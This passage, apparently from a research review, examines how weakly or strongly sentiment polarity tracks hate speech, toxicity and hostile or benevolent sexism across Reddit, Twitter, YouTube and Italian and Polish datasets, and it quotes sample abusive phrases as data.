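In *Catching Stray Balls*, Hill (2025) scored the sentiment of 62 million posts written between 2008 and 2024 on 41 Reddit forums for football clubs, a far larger collection than the Reddit, Wikipedia and Kaggle ones. He used TweetNLP, a language model trained on tweets, and put its output on a scale from −1 to +1. He then identified three overlapping kinds of problem post. Hateful posts contained a term from the word list of Davidson and colleagues, obscene posts contained a word from a public list of swear words, and toxic posts were flagged by a second language model, which he could run on only a tenth of the collection.

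Hill measured the differences with Cliff's delta, the probability that a post from one group scores higher than a post from another, minus the probability that it scores lower. A delta of −0.5 means that a hateful post scores below an ordinary one in about 75% of random pairs, counting each tie as half.

| Posts | Number | Average sentiment | Cliff's delta against all posts | Scores lower in a random pair |
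|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.4 million | −0.10 | | |
| Hateful (word list) | 281,110 | −0.56 | −0.50 | 75% |
| Toxic (model) | 586,222 | −0.52 | −0.47 | about 74% |
| Obscene (word list) | 9.8 million | −0.37 | −0.30 | 65% |

These gaps are substantial and similar in size to the one implied by the Kaggle correlation. Obscenity has the weakest link to negative sentiment because fans also swear when they are happy. Hill reasonably concluded from the gaps that sentiment could be a supplementary signal for finding problem posts.

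Because few posts are hateful, negative sentiment alone is of limited use for finding them. TweetNLP rated 36% of all the posts, more than 22 million, as negative. Even if these included every hateful post, only about one in eighty of the negative posts would be hateful.

Sentiment also varied with match results. During matches, posts averaged −0.25 when the club went on to lose and +0.07 when it won. That difference of 0.32 is larger than the 0.27 gap between obscene posts and the whole collection. A sentiment cut-off would therefore flag more posts from the forums of losing clubs, even if their members were no more abusive.

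Hill acknowledges weaknesses in his labels and data. He removed "villain" from the hate list because Aston Villa are nicknamed the Villans. References to shirt colours, such as "the whites", can cause false positives, and many Tottenham supporters call themselves by an antisemitic slur. Moderators and users may also have deleted some of the worst posts before he collected the data. Most importantly, he states that part of the correlation is probably a product of his method, since the swear words and slurs that put a post into a problem group also lower its sentiment score.

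### Extremist, racist and incel posts

De Smedt, Jaki and colleagues (2018), in *Multilingual Cross-domain Perspectives on Online Hate Speech*, studied eight collections of jihadist, extremist, racist and sexist posts. They scored them with open-source dictionaries of word sentiment, which typically reach an F1 of about 80. Jihadist tweets were more negative than random tweets, and tweets by German right-wing extremists were more negative still. About 65% of the material from an incel forum was negative, as was about 75% of the Dutch racist material. (Incels, short for "involuntary celibates", are men who blame women for their lack of sexual partners.)

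About a quarter of the racist posts and a third of the incel posts were not negative, according to the dictionaries. Some of the negative incel posts were probably not misogynous, since despair lowers a sentiment score as readily as contempt does. De Smedt and colleagues found misogyny in about 30% of the messages they had collected from the forum, and they describe its members as lonely, socially anxious and inclined to feel that society has left them behind.

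The dictionaries worked less well on South African tweets about Orania, a community that seeks to preserve Afrikaner culture. Many of the dictionaries give "apartheid" a negative score, so a tweet offering to explain how Orania came about after apartheid ended counted as negative. Tweets defending Orania were less often negative than tweets attacking it, as one would expect in any argument between defenders and critics.

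De Smedt and colleagues also point out that people can spread hate without hateful language. Some accounts mostly shared news reports of crimes, choosing only those that fitted their view of foreigners. Jaki and De Smedt (2018) found in *Right-wing German Hate Speech on Twitter* that the average account in their German collection posted such a report every three hours. A report of a stabbing contains negative words whoever shares it, so the sentiment of a single tweet does not show whether the account is run by a local newspaper or by a campaign against refugees.

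Jaki and De Smedt compared more than 50,000 German tweets from 112 right-wing accounts with 50,000 "safe" tweets. They found the right-wing accounts by searching for slurs and checking that each account had posted several offensive tweets. Of the safe tweets, 20,000 came from elected politicians and 30,000 from ordinary users writing about things like family, work and holidays. Using SentiWS, a list of German words scored for sentiment, they rated 32% of the right-wing tweets and 22% of the safe ones as negative.

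The link is much weaker here than in the football forums. With two groups of equal size, those percentages correspond to a correlation of about 0.11, so polarity accounts for about 1% of the variance. A classifier trained on words and fragments of words told the groups apart with precision and recall of 84%, so they did differ in other ways. The thousands of words typical of one group included "Volk" (people) and "Kopftuch" (headscarf), which are not negative in themselves.

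The gap in sentiment between hateful and harmless tweets is probably larger than it looks in this collection. The right-wing set contains everything the accounts posted, including good wishes for someone's holiday, and some of the insults are new compounds that an older word list is unlikely to include. The tweets can also be ironic, as when a user writes of "peaceful Islam". With 68% of tweets showing no negative sentiment, a system that flagged posts by polarity would have a serious problem.

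### Tweets and YouTube comments

*Offensive Language and Hate Speech Detection with Deep Learning and Transfer Learning* (Wei, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) used TextBlob, a tool that rates polarity from −1 to +1, to score the 24,783 tweets in the public version of the dataset by Davidson and colleagues. Tweets that crowd workers had labelled hate speech were negative on average, those labelled offensive averaged around 0, and those labelled neither averaged about +0.08.

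Average sentiment separated hate speech from the other tweets but barely separated offensive tweets from inoffensive ones, whose averages differed by only 0.08 on a scale two units wide. This fits the dataset, in which much of the offensive language was banter and rap lyrics. Wei and colleagues do not give the spread of scores within each class, so the averages cannot be converted into an effect size or used to estimate how many tweets a cut-off would misclassify.

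Despite its title, *Hate Speech and Sentiment of YouTube Video Comments* (Hofmann, Sommermann and colleagues, 2025) does not measure how negative wording correlates with hate. The study used German comments on news videos about Israel and Palestine, collected in October and November 2023. Its three "sentiment" labels were pro-Israel, pro-Palestine and neutral, so they recorded stance rather than polarity.

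Their hate speech figures are also hard to compare with others. Of the 944 distinct comments they labelled, 64.55% counted as hate speech, but their definition included vulgar and profane language, and they had tried to balance the labels for training. When they ran their models on a larger set, they estimated that 40.4% of comments under public broadcasters' videos were hate speech, against 31.6% for private channels. Comments on public broadcasters' videos also took sides slightly more often (36.4% against 31.6%).

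This pattern is weak evidence that hate and partisanship go together, because it comes from only two groups of videos and does not show that the same comments were both hateful and partisan. Hofmann and colleagues warn moderators against mistaking strong opinions for hate speech, and cite "free Palestine" as a comment that needs careful scrutiny.

### Anger, disgust and sadness

Even if abuse correlates only weakly with polarity, it could correlate more strongly with particular emotions. Schäfer and Kistner (2023), in *HS-EMO*, tested this on 1,000 English tweets from a collection already labelled for hate speech, offensive language and profanity. They added a label for the emotion each tweet's author seemed to feel. When two emotions were possible, the annotator chose the one more likely to have prompted the tweet.

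| Author's emotion | Hateful, offensive or profane (648 tweets) | Harmless (352 tweets) |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 43% | 21% |
| Disgust | 21% | 9% |
| Sadness | 7% | 32% |
| Fear | 5% | 14% |
| Joy | 12% | 10% |
| Surprise | 6% | 6% |
| None or unclear | 6% | 8% |

Anger and disgust were more than twice as common in the abusive tweets. Sadness was more than four times as common in the harmless ones, many of which expressed sympathy for people who were ill or dying. Schäfer and Kistner observed that angry and disgusted tweets tended to blame someone, while sad ones tended to be about an event or a general situation.

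Anger, disgust, sadness and fear together account for 76% of the abusive tweets and 76% of the harmless ones, so a sentiment tool that recognised negative feeling perfectly would have labelled the same share of each group negative. Anger and disgust alone account for 64% of the abusive tweets and 30% of the harmless ones, a correlation of 0.32 between these two emotions and abuse.

The pattern is less clear for hate speech alone. Of the 175 tweets that attacked a group, 93% expressed one of the four negative emotions, compared with 86% of the offensive tweets and 62% of the merely profane ones. Joy was the main emotion in 21% of the profane tweets. Among only the hateful and harmless tweets, hate speech has a correlation of about 0.20 with negative emotion in general and 0.39 with anger or disgust.

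Two of the hateful tweets expressed joy. In one, the author enthusiastically sided with someone while blaming China for spreading the virus. Schäfer and Kistner suggest that such authors enjoy belonging to a group united against somebody else.

A single annotator assigned all the emotion labels, so nobody can check how consistent they are. The annotator's definition of disgust included contempt, which is close to the definition of hate speech, and this probably explains part of the link. The tweets also date from the Covid-19 pandemic and mostly concern India, where people had much to be sad about. Sadness would be rarer in a collection about television or sport, and ordinary polarity would probably do better there. Training a detector on the emotion labels did not improve its results.

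Posts on other subjects can also be negative without being abusive. In *The Tone of Awareness*, Ferraz de Arruda, Teixeira and colleagues (2026) collected 28,341 TikTok videos posted around Mental Health Awareness Month in 2023 and 2024, along with 80,130 comments. They used one model to score the polarity of the text and another, Detoxify, to estimate the probability that it was toxic. Videos about depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder and "venting" leaned negative, but median video toxicity was close to zero in every topic.

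The comments were more positive than the videos overall, but they included more of the highly toxic outliers. Under videos about suicide prevention, for example, the typical comment was supportive, but a few were very toxic. A search of this collection for negative posts would mostly find people describing their own distress. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues do not report how sentiment and toxicity correlate in individual comments, so the toxic outliers may well have been negative too.

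*Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) found a similar pattern for fear when it compared 11 groups of coordinated accounts with ordinary users. Across the groups, the correlation between raised toxicity and raised fear was −0.03. The group with by far the most fearful posts had negligible toxicity, which shows that a group's posts can be very fearful without being toxic, though the most toxic group was also unusually fearful. With only 11 groups, the study could have missed even a moderate correlation.

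In *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025), Xu, Fan and colleagues found that more toxic users tended to be less pessimistic. They studied people who discussed misinformation related to the 2016 and 2020 US elections and the QAnon conspiracy theory on Twitter and Reddit. They joined each user's posts into one text, then measured toxicity with Google's Perspective and pessimism with an emotion model. The correlation was negative in all 12 combinations of platform, topic and political side, ranging from −0.08 to −0.31. A plausible reason is that people who attack opponents are often confident, and people who have given up hope have less reason to argue.

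Xu and colleagues also scored users with VADER and found that many were either clearly positive or clearly negative. This is probably partly because they combined each user's posts into one text. VADER adds up word scores and then scales the total to between −1 and 1, so a long text that leans slightly one way ends up near an extreme. A total of 15, for instance, becomes 0.97. A user's combined score is therefore a poor guide to the tone of any single post.

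### How the collection affects the result

Hate speech is rare, so researchers usually look for it where they expect to find it. Davidson and colleagues searched for hate terms, and Jaki and De Smedt chose accounts that used slurs. Such searches tend to miss abuse in mild wording, which makes abusive posts look more negative than they are on the platform as a whole. Searching by keyword also fills the harmless group with swearing and banter, which makes harmless posts look more negative. The first effect strengthens the correlation and the second weakens it, and researchers cannot measure either from a collection gathered this way.

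The sentiment tool and the abuse label may also depend on the same words. If a tool scores insults as strongly negative and the annotators or word lists treat insults as a sign of abuse, some correlation is guaranteed. Hill's hate and obscenity groups are the clearest case. This problem affects Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury's correlations less, because their sentiment lists lacked so many insults. Adding the insults would have raised the correlations but made the tool partly an abuse detector, so its agreement with abuse labels would be weaker evidence about tone.

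Programs produced the abuse labels for Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury's Reddit comments and Hill's toxic posts, and the toxicity scores used by Xu and colleagues and by Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues. A correlation between two programs' results shows that they respond to similar features of a text, which may or may not be the features that make it abusive. Community Sift's over-cautious rules probably weakened the Reddit correlation, while a toxicity model that gives too much weight to swearing would correlate more strongly with a sentiment model that does the same. However, the strongest of Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury's three correlations was with the judgements of human crowd workers, so machine labels alone do not explain the link.

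The choice of comparison group can matter as much as the choice of abusive posts. Jaki and De Smedt's safe tweets were partly about family and holidays, and 22% were negative. Schäfer and Kistner's harmless tweets were about a health disaster, and 76% expressed a negative emotion. The methods differ, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but they show that the baseline can vary widely. If Jaki and De Smedt had compared the right-wing tweets with newspaper reports about crime, their ten-point gap might have vanished or reversed.

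The correlation also depends on the share of abusive posts, even if the tool separates abusive from other posts equally well. In the Kaggle collection, where 10% of the comments are toxic, the correlation of −0.32 corresponds to average sentiment scores for toxic and other comments that are about 1.1 standard deviations apart. The same separation would give a correlation of about −0.49 if half the comments were toxic, and about −0.11 if only 1% were. Correlations from collections with different shares of abuse are therefore not directly comparable, and one from a balanced research dataset will overstate the link on a platform where abuse is rare.

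A cleaner measurement would use a random sample of a platform's posts, with one group of people labeling abuse and another labeling polarity. But if hateful posts were as rare as the word-list matches in Hill's forums, at 0.45% of all posts, annotators would have to read about 110,000 posts to find 500 hateful ones.

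## Sexist and misogynous posts with hostile, neutral and affectionate wording

Sentiment tools have particular trouble with sexism because some of it is phrased as praise. Psychologists described sexism as a mixture of hostility and affection years before anyone looked for that mixture in social media posts. Their theory implies that negative wording will be a good clue to hostile sexism but a misleading one for affectionate sexism.

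### Ambivalent sexism theory

Glick and Fiske (1996), in *The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory*, argued that sexism includes both hostile sexism, which is antipathy towards women, and benevolent sexism, which feels positive to the person who holds it. They tested a questionnaire with a separate scale for each in six studies with 2,250 respondents. People who scored high on one scale tended to score high on the other, even though the scales express opposite evaluations of women. Someone who writes a gallant post may therefore hold hostile views too. The hostile scale correlated with negative attitudes towards women, and the benevolent scale correlated with positive ones, but only among men who were not students.

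The theory traces both forms to three sources: paternalism, beliefs about how the sexes differ, and heterosexual relationships. Glick and Fiske explain in *Hostile and benevolent sexism* that each benevolent attitude has a hostile equivalent. Most of the examples below are tweets from Jha and Mamidi's *When does a Compliment become Sexist?* (2017) or questionnaire items from *Ambivalent Sexism and Religion*. The flirting example is invented.

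| Source | Hostile form | Benevolent form |
|---|---|---|
| Paternalism | "Women should stay at home." | "Women should be cherished and protected by men." |
| Gender differences | "Women are incompetent at work." | "Many women have a quality of purity that few men possess." |
| Heterosexual relationships | "She only flirts to get her own way." | "What is man without the love of a woman!" |

The benevolent examples contain warm words such as "cherished" and "love", so a sentiment tool would probably rate them positive. "Women should stay at home" is hostile sexism, but it contains no insult or angry word, so a tool that looks words up in a list would probably rate it neutral.

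One text can also contain both hostile and benevolent sexism. *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (2026) therefore labels each speech separately for each form, so a speech can have both labels or neither. A single polarity score cannot represent a combination of the two. For example, a tool that adds up word scores may rate "women are wonderful mothers and hopeless managers" as neutral because the scores for "wonderful" and "hopeless" offset each other.

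Benevolent sexism can do harm despite its affectionate tone. For example, portraying women as more virtuous than men makes them more responsible for sexual morality, according to *Ambivalent Sexism and Religion*. Jha and Mamidi cite research by Dardenne and colleagues (2007) in which benevolent sexism harmed women's cognitive performance more than hostile sexism did.

Under the annotation rules of *GENDIS* (2026), a collection of YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria, benevolent sexism is always labeled "gender negative", while general insults that have nothing to do with gender are labeled "neutral". These labels describe a comment's attitude to gender, so reading them as sentiment labels would give the wrong sentiment for both kinds of comment.

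### Compliments on Twitter

Jha and Mamidi set out to build a classifier for benevolent sexism, which earlier work on detection had largely ignored. They searched Twitter for phrases and hashtags that often accompany it, including "as good as a man", "smart for a girl", "love of a woman" and "#womensday", and collected 95,292 tweets. Using the benevolent forms of Glick and Fiske's three sources as criteria, they identified 7,205 of these as benevolently sexist, or 712 without the retweets. Three 23-year-old non-activist feminists then checked the labels, and their agreement was 0.74 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

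For the other two classes, Jha and Mamidi used Waseem and Hovy's 2016 hate-speech dataset. Its 2,254 distinct sexist tweets became the "hostile" class, and 7,129 tweets that were neither sexist nor racist became "others". Many of the hostile tweets were about contestants on the Australian cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*.

To measure polarity, Jha and Mamidi split each tweet into phrases, scored the phrases with two sentiment word lists and added up the scores.

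| Polarity | Hostile | Benevolent | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 86.5% | 2.8% | 15.7% |
| Neutral | 10.5% | 14.2% | 76.9% |
| Positive | 3.1% | 83.1% | 7.3% |

Negative wording is a strong clue to open hostility. If these percentages hold for the distinct tweets, a filter that flagged every negative tweet would catch about 1,950 of the 2,254 hostile ones. Across hostile and other tweets, the correlation between hostility and negative wording is about 0.64, well above the 0.24 to 0.38 that Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury found for toxic comments. The share of hostile tweets that are negative is also higher than the 65% that De Smedt and colleagues found in material from an incel forum, where much of the writing was not about women.

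The same filter would catch only about 20 of the 712 benevolently sexist tweets, along with roughly 1,120 harmless ones. It would be more than five times as likely to flag a harmless tweet as a benevolently sexist one, so the correlation between benevolent sexism and negative wording is about −0.11. For both kinds of sexism together, the filter would have a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.66.

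The contrast between the two sexist classes is probably exaggerated. Jha and Mamidi define benevolent tweets as sexist with positive sentiment and hostile tweets as sexist with explicitly negative emotion, so polarity is part of the definition. Several of their search phrases also contain words that sentiment lists usually rate as positive, such as "good", "smart" and "love". The 86.5% figure for hostile tweets is less circular, because Waseem and Hovy had labelled those tweets for a different purpose. But they were collecting hate speech, so their collection may contain few hostile tweets with neutral wording.

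Jha and Mamidi then trained three classifiers to sort tweets into the three classes. A support vector machine, which learns a boundary between classes from how often words occur, found 69% of the benevolent tweets with a precision of 0.97, but only 33% of the hostile ones. A neural network that processes the words in order found 77% of the benevolent tweets and 65% of the hostile ones, with lower precision (0.69 and 0.57). FastText, a classifier from Facebook that uses words and short word sequences, performed best. It labelled 87% of tweets correctly, compared with about 71% if every tweet had been labelled "others".

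The collection method made the task much easier than it would be on Twitter. Every benevolent tweet came from a search for particular phrases and hashtags, and the most frequent three-word sequences in that class, such as "act like man", largely repeat those search terms. The harmless tweets came from a different dataset, where these phrases were probably rare, so a classifier could do well by recognising the search terms.

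Jha and Mamidi left out more than 88,000 tweets from their search that they judged not to be benevolently sexist. Including these tweets would have made the test harder, since they would have contained harmless uses of the search phrases, such as a review of an actress who had to walk like a man for a role. Only 7.6% of the search results were benevolently sexist, so a classifier that had learned only the search terms would have had a precision of about 0.08 on the full set. Jha and Mamidi acknowledge that their search terms biased the collection and probably missed many forms of benevolent sexism.

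They also noticed that, counting retweets, each benevolent tweet appeared about ten times in the data on average, compared with 1.5 times for each hostile one. They suggest that people share benevolent sexism more because it seems harmless or romantic. The two classes came from different searches at different times, so this is weak evidence about sharing. If people do share benevolent sexism more, a filter based on negative sentiment would miss the most widely shared sexist posts.

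### Emotions in sexist tweets

Sharifirad and Matwin (2019) thought two categories were too few. In *When a Tweet is Actually Sexist*, they began with nine, including benevolent sexism, threats and insults about women's looks. When thirteen people labelled 50 tweets with these categories, their agreement was poor (Fleiss' kappa of 0.30). After the researchers merged the categories into five, kappa rose to 0.70. Benevolent sexism became part of "indirect harassment", which also covers stereotypes and sexist remarks without swearing, such as telling a contestant to "Tone down the self promo and just cook".

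In *How is Your Mood When Writing Sexist tweets?*, Sharifirad, Matwin and Jafarpour (2019) trained several classifiers on a public dataset of tweets labelled for emotion, then used the most accurate one to estimate the emotions in 800 sexist tweets. In their scheme, "sexual harassment" includes insults and name-calling, and "physical harassment" includes remarks about women's bodies and abilities.

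| Category | Tweets | Joy | Surprise or anticipation | Anger, disgust, sadness or pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect harassment | 260 | 46% | 38% | 4% |
| Sexual harassment | 417 | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| Physical harassment | 123 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

As in Jha and Mamidi's polarity scores, cruder abuse was overwhelmingly negative, while sexism without insults was rarely negative. Sharifirad and colleagues give "she plays as good as a boy" as an example of a tweet expressing surprise.

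The emotion labels are much less reliable than they look, however. A second set of classifiers rated the intensity of each emotion, and gave the highest rating for joy to 390 of the 417 sexual harassment tweets and the highest rating for anger to 380, so at least 353 tweets got the highest rating for both. The classifiers probably worked badly on a kind of tweet they had not been trained on, although some people do enjoy being abusive, as Sharifirad and colleagues suggest. They also suggest that the joy in indirect harassment is often sarcastic, in which case the classifier was responding to cheerful words and its output is weak evidence of the author's mood.

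### Why a group's average sentiment can mislead

Researchers sometimes compare the average sentiment of texts about women and men to see which group people treat worse. An audit of LAION-400M shows how this comparison can mislead. The dataset contains about 400 million images and captions from the web, and developers use it to train image models. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to find the people in the images and label their apparent gender. They then scored the sentiment of the captions of images that showed only women or only men.

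VADER scored captions of images of women as more positive than captions of images of men. After Girrbach and colleagues excluded captions that scored exactly zero, 21% of those for women were negative, compared with 33% for men, and the average scores were 0.12 for women and 0.06 for men. A trained sentiment classifier gave the same ordering. But a hate-speech model rated the captions for women as hateful more often at every cut-off they tried, and it also rated them more often as aggressive and as hateful towards a specific target.

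Captions of images of men were more negative partly because of their subject matter. Men appeared with crime words 57% more often than their share of the images would predict, and a caption about an arrest is negative without being abusive. The same probably applies to people the software labelled Middle Eastern, who had the most negative captions of any ethnic group (40%) and appeared with crime words about three times as often as expected. A model could learn a harmful stereotype from that association, but this is a different problem from insults in captions.

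The hate scores also need caution, because the model was trained mainly on hate against women and immigrants and could flag captions about women more readily. Girrbach and colleagues also found that many of the highest scores were for sexually explicit content, some of which may be degrading and some merely pornographic. The audit shows that a group can have better average sentiment and worse hate scores at the same time, but it doesn't establish how much misogyny the captions contain.

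Comments about women can have a higher average sentiment score than comments about men even when all the abuse is aimed at women. Suppose a sports site has 100 comments on women's matches, of which 90 are friendly (+0.3 each) and 10 are misogynous insults (−0.6 each), for an average of 0.21. Another 100 comments are about men's matches, with 60 friendly ones (+0.3 each) and 40 complaints about defeats and injuries (−0.3 each), for an average of 0.06. If the ten insults were instead leering compliments that scored +0.5 each, the women's average would rise to 0.32, which is higher than the average of the friendly comments alone.

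The share of negative comments is an unreliable measure of hostility. *Female YouTube Content Creators in Bangladesh* (2026), which scores the sentiment of comments on women's channels, notes that a negative comment may be criticism or misogynous abuse, and that a low negative share does not mean hostility is rare. It cites an analysis of 5,929 Facebook comments in which 46.57% were misogynistic bullying. Because it leaves out replies to comments, where quarrels may take place, it treats its negative share as a lower bound on hostility. But the negative comments include ordinary criticism, so their share could be higher or lower than the share of hostile comments.

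### Words that are insults only in some contexts

Sometimes a text's polarity depends on which meaning of a word the author intends. In Italian, *balena* can mean a whale or, as an insult, a fat woman, and *gallina* can mean a hen or a stupid woman. *PejorativITy* (Muti, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2024) tested whether working out the intended meaning first would improve misogyny detection.

They listed 24 such words and collected 50 tweets for each, 1,200 in all. After pilot rounds with six annotators, one expert in gender studies and linguistics labelled whether each tweet used the word as an insult and whether the tweet was misogynous.

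| | Word used as an insult | Word used neutrally | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misogynous | 391 | 6 | 397 |
| Not misogynous | 190 | 613 | 803 |

The correlation between the labels for insulting use of the word and for misogyny is 0.70. Flagging every tweet that used its word as an insult would find 98% of the misogynous tweets with a precision of 0.67. The polarity of a word in context can therefore be a much better signal than the polarity of a whole post. Recall would be far lower on Twitter in general, because Muti and colleagues collected only tweets that contained one of the 24 words, and most misogynous posts contain none of them.

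Most of the 190 false positives were insults aimed at men or quotations of somebody else's words. In one tweet, the author uses the insult "whale" kindly, asking a friend how she can call herself that when she is beautiful.

Compliments also caused disagreement. In the pilot, men tended not to regard sexually objectifying compliments as insulting. Muti and colleagues counted "Wow, you're a doll!" as a pejorative use of "doll" because it treats the woman as an object. They did not necessarily count such tweets as misogynous, since the writer expresses no hatred. They suggest that one similar greeting is benevolent sexism, which a detector trained on their misogyny labels would learn not to flag.

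Muti and colleagues then trained AlBERTo, a language model for Italian tweets, to decide whether a word was an insult in context. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.82. They passed its predictions to a second AlBERTo model that detected misogyny, either by adding a note to the end of the tweet or by replacing the ambiguous word with a clear one, such as "cetacean" or "fat" for *balena*.

| Input to the misogyny model | Macro-F1 |
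|---|---|
| Tweet alone | 0.68 |
| Note added, meaning predicted by the first model | 0.75 |
| Word replaced, meaning predicted by the first model | 0.77 |
| Note added, meaning labelled by the expert | 0.83 |
| Word replaced, meaning labelled by the expert | 0.87 |

The model wrongly flagged 25 of the 68 harmless tweets in the test set when given only the tweet, 16 with the note and 21 with the replacement. The test set had only 28 misogynous tweets, so the exact gains are uncertain, but their direction is plausible because the expert's labels helped more than the model's predictions did.

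The benefit was small on two larger Italian collections from shared tasks, in which research teams compete on the same data. On test tweets containing one of the 24 words, the note raised macro-F1 from 0.79 to 0.82 in one collection and from 0.77 to 0.81 in the other. But only 34 of 1,000 test tweets in the first and 192 of 1,000 in the second contained such a word, so the overall scores barely changed. Replacing words did not help. Working out what an ambiguous word means is useful where such words are common, but most misogynous tweets in these collections were explicit.

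General chatbots of the time also had trouble with these meanings. When Muti and colleagues gave Mistral, an open model from 2023, a tweet that called a woman a *cozza* ("mussel", an insult for an unattractive woman), its output described the tweet's author as admiring how beautiful something was.

### Misogyny without aggression

The larger of those two collections, from a 2020 competition, has separate labels for misogyny and aggressiveness. A misogynous tweet counts as aggressive if it openly or covertly encourages or legitimises violence against women. *Misogyny and Aggressiveness Tend to Come Together and Together We Address Them* (Muti, Fernicola and Barrón-Cedeño, 2022) uses this collection to test whether a program should detect misogyny and aggressiveness together.

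In the 5,000 training tweets, 1,783 of the 2,337 misogynous ones (76%) were aggressive, meaning that they encouraged or excused violence. In the test set, only 176 of the 500 misogynous tweets (35%) were aggressive. The paper's title fits the training tweets but not most of the misogynous test tweets. The difference also shows that the overlap between misogyny and aggression depends on which tweets researchers collect.

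These figures show that a detector looking for violent language would miss many misogynous posts. They do not measure sentiment, since a tweet that calls women stupid is misogynous and negative but not aggressive in this sense.

Aggressive language is also a poor guide to misogyny when a model's training data lacks examples of harmless anger. Muti and colleagues trained one model to recognise aggressiveness using only misogynous tweets, and it flagged an average of 258 of the 500 non-misogynous test tweets. A model trained on all 5,000 tweets, with the non-misogynous ones labelled as not aggressive, flagged 11.

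The team read these errors and judged that about 80% of the flagged tweets were aggressive, but not towards women. One user wanted to slap the children playing music under his sleeping father's window. The remaining errors involved swearing or ambiguous words. The best system first decided whether a tweet was misogynous and only then whether it was aggressive, the reverse of staged designs that start with a tone filter. Its average F1 over the two tasks was 76.75, compared with 74.38 for the competition winner.

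### Implicit misogyny and stereotypes

Some misogynous comments make sense only to readers who know what they refer to. *RAGing Against Misogyny* (Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "If only patriarchy existed", posted under a news story about Elena Cecchettin. Her sister Giulia was murdered by an ex-boyfriend in 2023, and Elena blamed a patriarchal culture. The comment contains no insult or other wording that a sentiment tool could recognise as hostile.

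Crescenzi and colleagues tested whether background knowledge helps a language model recognize misogyny in such comments. They used 1,120 implicitly misogynous Facebook comments in Italian and 2,344 misogynous messages in English. They asked Llama 3.1, a small open model with 8 billion parameters, whether each one was misogynous. In some tests they added the news headline to the model's instructions. In others they also added related passages from Wikipedia, a slang dictionary, or two books on misogyny and anti-feminism.

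| Information given to the model | Share of Italian comments recognised |
|---|---|
| Comment alone | 77% to 84%, depending on the language of the instructions |
| Comment and headline | 87% to 89% |
| Comment, headline and passages from the books | 92% |

Passages from the slang dictionary gave a similar result (up to 92%), and those from Wikipedia did not improve on the headline. Retrieval lowered the share of English messages that the model recognised, from 97% with no help to 81% with the slang dictionary and 72% with the books. The English messages contain more slurs and crude jokes, so they were easier to recognise without retrieval, and irrelevant passages may have interfered.

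Every item in both collections is misogynous, so the study measures only recall, and a model that called everything misogynous would have scored 100%. The extra passages may have helped the model interpret the Italian comments, or a page about feminism may have made it more likely to answer yes regardless of the comment. Without harmless comments, the study can't show which happened.

The model's explanations were better evidence of its understanding than its labels. Two of the researchers rated samples of the explanations from 0 (unsupported or wrong) to 2 (correct and well supported), without knowing which system had written each one. For the Italian comments, the average rose from 0.59 with the headline alone to 0.93 with passages from the books. The model often chose the right label without identifying what made the comment misogynous.

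Labels can also separate open contempt from stereotyping. *Divided by discipline?* (Dutta, Banducci and Camargo, 2024) reviewed 48 studies of online sexism and misogyny and found that computational work tends to define them narrowly. Some researchers treat sexism and misogyny as the same thing, others treat misogyny as the more extreme form, and detection research has often overlooked sexism that involves no hatred.

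*A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* (Gajewska, 2026) separates misogynous comments from those that stereotype women without open hostility. The dataset contains 867 Facebook comments about a media controversy involving Anna Lewandowska, a Polish influencer. Two commercial language models, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, labelled each comment, and an expert settled their disagreements. The final labels were 377 misogynous, 44 stereotyping and 446 neutral. On a random sample of 100 comments that an expert labelled separately, the models agreed only moderately with the expert (kappas of 0.60 and 0.53).

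The two harmful classes are hard to separate. One of Gajewska's examples of stereotyping is a saying that a peasant woman can leave the cowshed but the cowshed will never leave her. Many readers would find it contemptuous, although it contains no swear word or direct insult.

Gajewska first tested whether detectors trained on general hate speech could recognise misogyny. She trained two Polish language models on harmless posts and posts that moderators had removed from the website Wykop. Their macro-F1 scores were 0.88 and 0.83 on other posts from that site, but fell to 0.57 and 0.51 on the Lewandowska comments, with misogyny and stereotyping counted together. The models could learn the task, since they reached 0.75 and 0.76 when she trained them on the Lewandowska comments instead.

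The drop may be partly due to the change of website and topic. The last two scores are also uncertain, because the stated training, validation and test sets total 1,041 comments, more than the dataset contains, which suggests some overlap. Even so, two models trained for broader safety moderation scored 0.69 and 0.63 without any training on her data, which suggests that broader training helps.

When Gajewska asked for all three labels, most models did much worse on stereotyping than on misogyny. The two basic Polish models had F1 scores of about 0.73 for misogyny but only 0.20 and 0.32 for stereotyping. HerBERT-Guard, one of the safety models, reached 0.67 for stereotyping after training on the comments. The dataset has only 44 stereotyping comments, so a test set with a fifth of the data would contain about nine, and one or two different answers would change these scores considerably.

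## Experiments that add sentiment to a detector

Sentiment is too weak a signal to detect abuse alone, but a detector could use it together with the words of a post. Researchers test this by training a detector with and without sentiment information and comparing the scores. Most papers report an improvement, but when the detector is a modern language model, the improvement is usually a few tenths of a point out of 100, which is hard to tell from chance.

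### Ways of adding sentiment

The oldest method adds sentiment scores to the features that describe the text. A simple detector represents each post as a list of numbers, one for each word or word pair in its vocabulary. Training gives each number a weight. The detector adds up the weighted numbers to get a total *z*, then converts it into a probability of hate with the formula 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)). To include sentiment, a researcher runs a tool such as VADER on the post and adds its score to the list, and training gives that score a weight too. Davidson and colleagues built their classifier this way.

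Suppose the words in each of two posts give a total of 0.4, or a probability of 0.60, and the weight on sentiment is −1.5. VADER scores "I hate immigrants" at −0.57, which raises the total to about 1.26 and the probability to 0.78. VADER scores "It would be great if women gave up voting" at +0.62, which lowers the total to −0.53 and the probability to 0.37. If the detector flags everything above 0.5, adding the sentiment score makes it miss the second post.

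Appending also works in neural networks. The encoder, which processes the text, condenses a post into several hundred numbers. The researcher appends the sentiment scores to those numbers, and a final layer computes the label from the combined list.

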